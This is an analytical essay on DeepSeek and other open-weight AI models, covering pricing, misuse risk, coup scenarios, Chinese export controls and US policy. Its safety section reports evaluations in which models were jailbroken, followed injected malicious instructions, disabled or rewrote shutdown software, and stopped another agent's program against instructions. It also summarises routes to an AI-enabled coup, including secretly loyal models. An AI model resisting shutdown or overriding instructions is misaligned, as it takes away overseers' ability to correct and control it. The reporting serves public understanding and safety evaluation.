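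### What the closed companies' revenue can show

By August 2026, open models had not stopped the leading companies from growing rich. Anthropic's revenue had grown about sevenfold since November 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still earned far more than their Chinese competitors.

But growing revenue doesn't rule out pressure on prices. If Anthropic had halved its average price while its customers used 14 times as many tokens, its revenue would still have risen sevenfold. Most of the period also came before the summer releases that Cloutier and colleagues consider the first open models to compete seriously for Anthropic's work.

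Revenue also understates how much cheaper models are used. The programming job that cost $1,200 a month on GPT-5.6 Sol in September cost $30 on V4.1-Flash. If two companies ran that job, one on each model, OpenAI would do half the work and receive almost 98% of the money. Open models could therefore be heavily used even though Anthropic and OpenAI received 89% of AI startups' revenue in 2026.

There is good evidence that people download open models in large numbers, that these models often cost much less than closed ones, and that they trail closed models by between three and eight months on most tests. A few customers, reportedly including Lindy, have switched to save money. The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI charge everyone else less as a result is an inference from how competition normally works. It is plausible, especially for their cheaper models, but nobody has separated the effect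 of open models from that of competition among the closed companies.

Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising money before other AI companies do, possibly by the end of 2026. The effects on their models would follow three to nine months later. If open models then fell further behind and closed companies raised their prices, that would be much stronger evidence that open models had been holding prices down.

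## Do the dangers of open release outweigh the protection against monopoly?

The dangers of the models DeepSeek has released so far probably don't outweigh the protection against monopoly. In safety tests, their dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed models, and British officials say that attackers who use AI are still exploiting old weaknesses. But by late 2026 the best closed models could break into a well-secured test network without human help, and an open model with that ability would be much more dangerous. Liu wanted everyone to have frontier models but did not discuss misuse.

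### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious customers, and close their accounts. Filters and monitoring work only on computers that the developer controls. People who have the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training too, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute.

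If testers discovered in March that a model released in January could help with a serious attack, Anthropic could add a filter that day or take the model offline. DeepSeek could do the same on its own service, but every other company selling the model would have to decide for itself. People with private copies could keep using the model as before, which protects customers from losing access but also lets criminals keep it.

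Closed models get out of control too, though their owners can at least switch them off. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models made by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic got into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords.

### How safe are DeepSeek's models?

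The early results were poor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in September 2025 tests using a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals), an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The US commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", but researchers outside government found similar weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the April V4-Pro preview 98–100% of the time.

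DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to study the finished V4-Pro. Concordia agreed its fee in advance and did not let DeepSeek review or change the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia concluded that V4-Pro was less dangerous in all five areas than the strongest closed and open models. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might reduce the knowledge needed for some work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

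The safeguards had improved since April but were still weak. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding outside filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the program meant to shut it down 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about that result because the model often showed signs of detecting the test. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro can leave the filters off, so the figures without filters are the relevant ones for open release.

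Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the October update of V4.1-Flash, the model Liu worked on. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with core members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of cases. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that agent alone. This behaviour can cause trouble even if nobody intends harm, because a company might leave an instruction out.

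Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so its abilities matter more than what it refuses to do. In April, CAISI estimated that V4-Pro could solve 32% of a set of hard hacking exercises, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. AISI found that V4-Pro matched a five-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks. Attackers also benefit from the low price that Liu wanted for everyone. On tasks that both models solved reliably, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for the Claude model.

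### What can the best closed models do?

The Last Ones is UK AISI's simulated company network. Breaking into it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 could also complete it, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. A one-in-ten success rate is not very reassuring if attempts are cheap. However, The Last Ones has no active defenders, and in a real network each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice.

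For a harder test, AISI built a network called Zero Energy, which had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but both Astra models did in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median cost was $168.

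The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and AISI had switched the safeguards off. OpenAI's customers get the model with its safeguards on. If the model were open, anyone could switch them off, and the test would be closer to real conditions in that respect.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI measured in July, one could match its hacking ability between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, but it wants defenders to use these months to prepare. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a shrinking gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a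 stake in the comparison, but AISI's measurements support him.

### What does an attacker gain from open weights?

Defenders of open release reply that attackers already have other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. An evaluator picks a specific threat and asks how easily people can already carry it out and how well existing defences stop them. The evaluator then looks for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse and asks how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research at the time had not made this comparison.

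Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 hospitals a year without a certain open model and 1,100 with it. The model's marginal harm is 100 break-ins a year, or only 20 if criminals could have carried out the other 80 with a stolen account for a closed model. If hospitals also use the open model to repair flaws and prevent 50 break-ins, releasing it makes them safer overall.

Real evidence on hacking began to arrive in autumn 2026. In September, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen attacks rise in step with AI's abilities. By November they had seen "a marked rise", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models therefore contribute to the problem,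 but attackers without one can sometimes buy illegal access to a closed model. These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

The extra harm so far seems to come from speed and volume. A small firm that left an old flaw unrepaired for years might have escaped attention when a person had to look for the flaw, but a program can now find it in minutes.

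Defenders use open models too. A hospital can use one to inspect its software without sending confidential code to another company, and AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work. AI in general is helping programmers repair flaws faster. The NCSC's head said that the developers of Linux repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more at first, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can let an agent try anything, while a hospital has to make sure that an automatic repair won't stop a ventilator.

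Judging releases by marginal risk also has a weakness. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless by comparison, yet the twentieth is about 2.7 times as dangerous as the starting point. A developer can also argue that its release adds no risk because a rival will soon publish something similar. If every developer reasons this way, they will publish models that none of them would have wanted to publish alone.

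### What if only a few people have it?

The opposing danger is that a small group uses advanced AI to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that seizing a country has required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, but if AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

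They describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could secretly train a model to serve the developer's interests, then sell it to an army or a government. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Open release would help most against a group with sole use of the best AI, because the group's opponents would have something comparable. It would also let outsiders examine a model for secret loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one. It would do little to stop a president from commanding an army of robots. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several independent institutions, which is possible without publishing weights. For example, a parliament and its auditors could have the same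 model as the government they oversee.

Like Liu, Amodei thinks a company like Anthropic could become dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he listed AI companies among those that might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and various governments. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say, and argued that the governance of such companies deserves close scrutiny. But Amodei wants outsiders to supervise such a company, while Liu wants it to lose its exclusive hold on the technology.

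Supervising AI models can itself concentrate access to them. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports critics' claim that Anthropic's warnings helped bring about the June order that shut foreigners out of its newest models. The *Financial Times* counted five words about risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 that Anthropic or Amodei published in 2026, about eight times OpenAI's rate. The count doesn't show that the warnings caused the order, but a government that believes a model is dangerous has an obvious reason to decide who may use it.

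### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about open weights

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models, the Trump administration considered action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. The letter places open weights in the tradition of open-source software, in passages quoted by Willison (2026).

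In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open weights as a category. He wrote that keeping American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has. Such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret, so his fear doesn't depend on whether it also publishes weights.

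His second concern is misuse, where he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release. He also thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons.

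This is less hostile to openness than Liu's readers might expect, but it could still leave the world without open frontier models. If developers can't keep dangerous abilities out of a downloadable model, the strongest open models will fail the tests. Amodei also wants to stop chip sales to China and large-scale distillation, which he says helps keep Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If he is right, both measures would set the open models Liu relies on further back.

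OpenAI itself released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, under a permissive licence in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even then it was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and that it added at most a little to what other open models could do in biology. This tests marginal risk with the safeguards removed, which is the right condition for open weights. However, OpenAI kept its best models closed, so Liu could fairly say that it shared only what didn't threaten its lead.

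### Many misusers or one controller?

Wide release increases the number of people who might misuse a model. Tight control leaves fewer possible misusers, but each has more power over everyone else. In the table, which uses invented probabilities, each company has a 1% chance per year of abusing its AI to take power, independently of the others. In the last row, one user in 100 million would attempt a mass-casualty attack during the decade.

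| Who has the strongest model | Chance of at least one such abuse in ten years | What everyone else could do |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 10% | Very little |
| Five equally strong companies | 39% | Resist with the other four companies' models |
| 100 million people | 63% | Depends on the kind of attack |

Abuse becomes more likely with each row. The single company still isn't the safest choice, because nobody could correct it if it went wrong. With five companies, an attempted takeover is more likely but also much more likely to fail.

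For the public as a whole, whether the dangers outweigh the protection depends on how well potential victims can defend themselves with the same AI. It often helps against hacking, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for the software's owner first. It helps much less against a new biological virus, because everyone could have an equally good model and still wait months for a vaccine. The case for open release is therefore strong for ordinary programming and research, weaker for advanced hacking, and weakest for biology.

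Several closed companies might provide much of the protection against a coup without giving criminals copies of their models. This is close to the present situation, but it would not satisfy Liu, whose *2077* has several companies in charge. The companies' checks on one another are also less independent than assumed in the table, because one government has legal power over most of them.

### Would a delay or a threshold satisfy Liu?

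A developer could sell access to a model first and publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. NIST confirms that Z.ai then released them.

A two-week delay gives owners little time to repair their computers. Suppose that each month they repair a third of the computers that still have a dangerous flaw. Then 82% would still be vulnerable after two weeks, and 9% after six months. A six-month delay would do far more good, but it would add to the lag that open models already have. At the rate of progress CAISI measured, six more months of lag would cut an open model's odds of solving a given task, relative to a frontier model's, by a factor of about seven.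 Most of that harm would fall on people without access to closed models.

Developers could also publish everything below some level of danger. DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 works roughly like this, and so would Amodei's tests. The threshold would apply to dangerous abilities, not general intelligence, so an open model might be excellent at law, teaching and design but know little about viruses. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separate modules, which he thinks might make open weights safer.

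Hacking ability is harder to separate from useful skills, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it also understands how it fails. Kimi K3 was much better at designing web pages than at attacking browsers, which suggests that a model can be good at building software without being as good at hacking it. By contrast, CAISI says that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model released four months earlier, while its overall ability matched one released six months earlier. AISI says that no current method guarantees the safety of open weights, though several used together could reduce the risk.

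A threshold would meet Liu's demand for most everyday work, but not for frontier models that are dangerous. A company could still sell everyone cheap access to those models through an app with safeguards. That would help someone who lacks money, like Ben in the earlier example, but Ben would have to trust the company to keep selling, and Liu does not trust the American companies to do that.

### "Others will build it anyway"

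Thresholds and delays work only if developers observe them even when their rivals might not. Liu kept writing kernels because he thought holding back on his own would change nothing.

The table shows the choice facing DeepSeek and a rival company. The first number in each cell is how well DeepSeek does, and the second is how well its rival does, counting both profit and safety. The numbers are invented.

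| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **DeepSeek races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, DeepSeek gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, DeepSeek gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for DeepSeek either way, and the same is true for the rival. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would have achieved nothing.

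An enforceable agreement changes the payoffs by penalizing racing. If a company loses 2 points whenever it races, its payoff from racing falls from 4 to 2 against a restrained rival, and from 2 to 0 against a racing one. Holding back is then better in both cases. A joint slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed would need some such penalty and a way to detect cheating.

Liu's and Amodei's warnings about the other side make agreement harder because they give each man's own side more reason to race. Liu compared Anthropic's winning to Hitler's getting the bomb first, and Amodei fears permanent military domination by China. If each believes that losing the race is worth −10 instead of 1, the penalty has to exceed 12 before a company will hold back against a rival it expects to cheat.

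Liu's argument also depends on what happens if everyone races. Suppose losing is again worth 1, but racing together brings a serious risk of disaster and is worth 0 to each company instead of 2. DeepSeek would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced. "Others will build it anyway" is a good reason to join the race only if losing it is worse than taking part. Someone who believes that the AI might escape control, or that a published model might lead to a pandemic, can't assume that losing is worse.

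Openness could weaken the motive to race. If DeepSeek expected a winning rival to share its model, losing might be worth 2.5, more than the 2 it gets when both race. This works only if each side believes the other would share, and Liu does not believe Anthropic would.

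## Can a Chinese company be relied on to keep AI open?

Nobody can force DeepSeek to publish its next model, and the Chinese government could forbid it to. A business that needs a steady supply of new open-weight models therefore shouldn't count on DeepSeek alone. It doesn't have to, because several other Chinese companies and a growing number of American ones also publish strong models.

### What has DeepSeek promised?

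Liang made the clearest promise in a July 2024 interview, when he said that DeepSeek would not change to closed source. That statement is not a contract, so customers could not enforce it. DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 is more detailed but hardly more binding, since the company can rewrite it.

The MIT licence binds DeepSeek, but only for models it has already published. DeepSeek's terms are still unusually generous. Brand and Lambert find its use of the MIT licence notable at a time when other licences are becoming more "bespoke and exclusionary". Tong (2026) warns in *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software* that Chinese licences can carry conditions Western users don't expect. In a November report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate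 separate agreements.

### Companies that closed their best models

If DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models, it would not be the first company to do so. Each company in the table published a leading model and later kept a newer flagship closed.

| Company | Country | Open-weight model | Later closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-2, November 2019 | GPT-3, June 2020 |
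| Mistral | France | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |

Alibaba sold its largest Qwen model only as a service but kept publishing other Qwen models. DeepSeek could do the same by publishing its Flash models and selling Pro only as a service. Most users would hardly notice, but it would badly weaken Liu's argument, because he wanted everyone to have the strongest AI.

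Companies also move from closed models to open ones. Baidu's chief executive had long argued for closed models, but the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 that December. A company that closes one model may open the next if it needs to win back developers.

### Investors and rising costs

High-Flyer's money once let Liang do without investors who wanted products to sell soon. But in October 2026, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

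Suppose these investors expect a return of 10% a year, or $1.5 billion. The hypothetical programming job that costs $30 a month on V4.1-Flash would leave DeepSeek about $27 after running costs, if the outside estimate of its margin is right. DeepSeek would need 4.6 million customers with jobs like this to earn $1.5 billion, before paying for any research. If it had to match the $21 that Morph would have charged for the same job, it would need 6.9 million. Shareholders would see the need for those extra 2.3 million customers as a result of keeping the models open. Tencent might mind less than other shareholders, because it has a large cloud business and can earn money by hosting open models.

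Higher training costs make openness harder to afford. Suppose a company would earn $500 million from a model if it published the weights, and $900 million if it didn't. If the model costs $100 million to develop, the company profits either way, and a founder who cares about openness can accept the smaller profit. If it costs $700 million, only the closed version is profitable, and somebody has to cover a $200 million loss to keep the weights open.

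In China, the state may be paying for open models. The committee chairmen write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. If they are right, continued open release depends partly on how long officials think it is worth funding.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The additions concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of these technologies and state the recipient, destination country and intended use.

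The draft treats publishing a model as an easy kind of export. The ministry's answers to reporters, released the same day, explain how the rules would apply to a model in the restricted category.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app or programming interface | No licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
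| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the full model for a customer abroad | Licence |
| Has already published the technology | Exempt |

The ministry says automatic licences should let a company export almost as soon as it files, so the difference between the first two rows is small for now. But the draft makes a closed service slightly simpler to offer abroad than open weights. Officials who grant licences automatically could also begin to examine applications later, though they have no such power over a model that people have already downloaded.

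Chinese companies would be breaking the law if they exported some kinds of AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. DeepSeek says it trains its models on web pages, documents, captioned images and public code, so its general models probably fall outside this ban.

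The proposals on hacking could matter more. The ministry wants to ban exports of technology for generating and varying malicious code with AI, and to restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It hasn't said that either proposal would cover general models. But as these models get better at hacking, an official who wanted to stop a release could more easily argue that one of them does.

DeepSeek quickly passed the first test, the registration rule that took effect on 16 October. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment. DeepSeek had published its update of V4.1-Flash on 17 October.

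Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the draft was overblown. They report that many people in geopolitical circles take the draft more seriously, because the government could later use the same framework to regulate China's AI industry. Others, whom Brand and Lambert trust on the subject, suspect the ministry may have been more concerned with deals like Meta's attempt to buy the Chinese startup Manus, which China blocked in April.

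### Why Beijing supports open models, for now

President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading this as settled policy. In the same speech Xi called for AI that is secure and controllable. Chinese law gives development and security equal weight, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Observers have predicted a crackdown since R1 came out in January 2025, but Chinese companies have kept publishing.

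Part of the official case resembles Liu's. Six weeks before his essay, China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argued that open-weight models would prevent corporate tech giants from keeping control of AI. Other supporters are more interested in national influence. According to the two House chairmen, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

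In 2025, the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan proposed in *China's AI Gambit* that China publish strong models first, then build its technical standards into the software around them, so that anyone who used the software would adopt the standards too. This was advice to the government, not official policy. Liu's example was the spread of the internet's basic protocols. The US government paid for their development and ordered its own networks to adopt them, while universities received the code free with a widely used operating system. Foreigners adopted the protocols because they worked, and American engineers gained lasting influence over the internet's rules.

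A state that supports open AI to gain influence has good reason to continue while its companies are behind. Free models win users who would otherwise buy American ones, and they give American companies little they don't already have. If DeepSeek took the lead, as the engineer hopes, each release would give the US government and military the best AI in the world. The chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Official support could end just when open models became good enough to do what the engineer wants.

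### Censorship and bias in the weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers had to test a model with at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. To limit excessive caution, it also had to answer at least 95% of a set of acceptable questions.

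These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not a copy running in a Brazilian hospital. But if a developer trains one set of weights for both markets, the Brazilian copy behaves the same way. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Those models are now old, so the figure may not apply to V4.1-Flash.

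Filters in DeepSeek's own app don't apply to a downloaded model, and users can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity asked experts to identify about 300 topics that China censors, collected some 40,000 questions on them, and trained R1 to answer factually. It then published the altered weights as R1 1776. Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Claude this way, whatever biases it has.

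Retraining works best on a bias somebody has noticed. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of baseline tests and 27% of tests that mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have caused the difference. They did not conclude that DeepSeek did this deliberately. A user who checked only R1's answers to political questions would have missed the problem, and the cause is hard to find without the training data.

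### The American order to remove DeepSeek

The US government can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can restrict who uses them in America. On 20 October 2026 it published a Department of Homeland Security order for civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department acted under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The order doesn't ban private use or apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions.

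It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and Brand and Lambert can't tell how much that phrase includes. Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, so an agency might have to remove an American company's model if the phrase is read broadly.

### What the House committees fear

The two committees had begun by asking how American companies use Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also wanted to know whether American policy leaves businesses to choose between expensive, closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

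IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of three companies:

- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has put 25 Chinese model families to use. It would need about six months to replace one model but could drop most of the others almost immediately.
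- Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees presented the companies as examples of a wider risk and, in the parts of the report Bot Mutiny reviewed, did not accuse them of breaking the law.

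The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, despite a warning from Congress in 2012, and the government later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

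The Huawei comparison is weaker than the chairmen suggest. A mobile network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while Airbnb can run Qwen without any contact with Alibaba. The committees accept that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash's answer also suggests that replacing most models takes far less time than replacing thousands of radio masts. Composer 2 supports the chairmen better, because customers can't replace a model they don't know they're using.

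They also warn that criminals use these models. They cite public reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars in compute. Both are serious arguments about whether to publish weights at all, but banning Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service would not stop hackers.

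Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had already called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The first claim is hard to test, but the second is plausible for a company that would have to switch to a more expensive model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to choose the cheaper option and ignore security. Montgomery thinks China is using state money to drive competitors out of the market.

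### Does this replace one concentration with another?

If most businesses built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, a few companies under one government would decide which open models those businesses got next. Defenders of open weights reply that nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. The table shows how fully that reply addresses the concern.

| Event | Copies already downloaded | The next model |
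|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stops publishing weights | Still work | Available only on DeepSeek's terms |
| China refuses an export licence | Still work | No open release abroad |
| Washington forbids an agency to use DeepSeek | The agency must remove them | The agency can't use it |

Downloading a model's weights protects a user from the supplier, but not from the user's own government. It is still much better protection than a Claude subscription. A Chinese supplier of open weights therefore has less power than an American supplier of closed ones with the same number of users.

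The protection gets weaker with time. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points in April 2026. If GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, V4-Pro would solve it about 7% of the time. Suppose open releases had stopped there, and the best closed models had kept gaining 460 points every eight months. On a task that the newest closed model solved half the time, V4-Pro's success rate would be 1% after six months and about 0.1% after a year. V4-Pro would still sort invoices as well as before, but someone who needed frontier AI to get ahead, like Ben in the earlier example, would be back in the trap.

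Users can reduce this risk by having several suppliers, preferably in more than one country. Suppose each open developer has a 30% chance of closing its models in a given year, independently of the others. Suppose also that the Chinese and American governments each have a 10% chance of making all their own companies close their models.

| Developers publishing open models | Chance that all of them stop within the year |
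|---|---|
| One Chinese company | 37% |
| Three Chinese companies | 12% |
| Six Chinese companies | 10% |
| Three Chinese and three American companies | 1.5% |

Adding more Chinese companies can't bring the chance below 10%, because one decision in Beijing would stop them all. Adding the three American companies therefore helps much more than adding three more Chinese ones. The calculation assumes that the two governments act independently and that all six models are good enough to replace one another.

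### Open models from other countries

The American models improved in 2026. Reflection, an American startup, released Beam 1.0 in the autumn with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Brand and Lambert call it the strongest American model under a permissive licence. It is not the most capable open model, but in their comparison only GPT-6 Astra needed fewer tokens to finish a task. Nvidia updated the middle-sized Nemotron, which has 120 billion parameters and can run on a powerful laptop. Mistral Large 3, a European model, is also free to download and modify.

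These models make Liu's argument less dependent on his employer. In his follow-up note, he hoped that DeepSeek "or other AI companies" committed to openness would win the race, and his reasoning does not require the winner to be Chinese. An American company that dislikes DeepSeek's politics, or sells software to the US government, can use Beam instead.

American open models don't yet replace the Chinese ones. In October the highest-ranked open model on the comparison site Artificial Analysis came from Xiaomi. The House chairmen found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they want a national effort to build one. Some American work would also suffer if Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, since Nvidia trains Nemotron with help from DeepSeek's models and Anysphere built Composer 2 on Moonshot's.

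Reflection will face the same choice as DeepSeek if it has to recover rising training costs. Nvidia has a more durable reason to publish, because it earns its money from chips, and every good open model gives customers another reason to buy them. It could keep giving models away long after a company that depends on selling tokens had stopped. But Liu would then be relying on the company closest to a monopoly to keep AI open.
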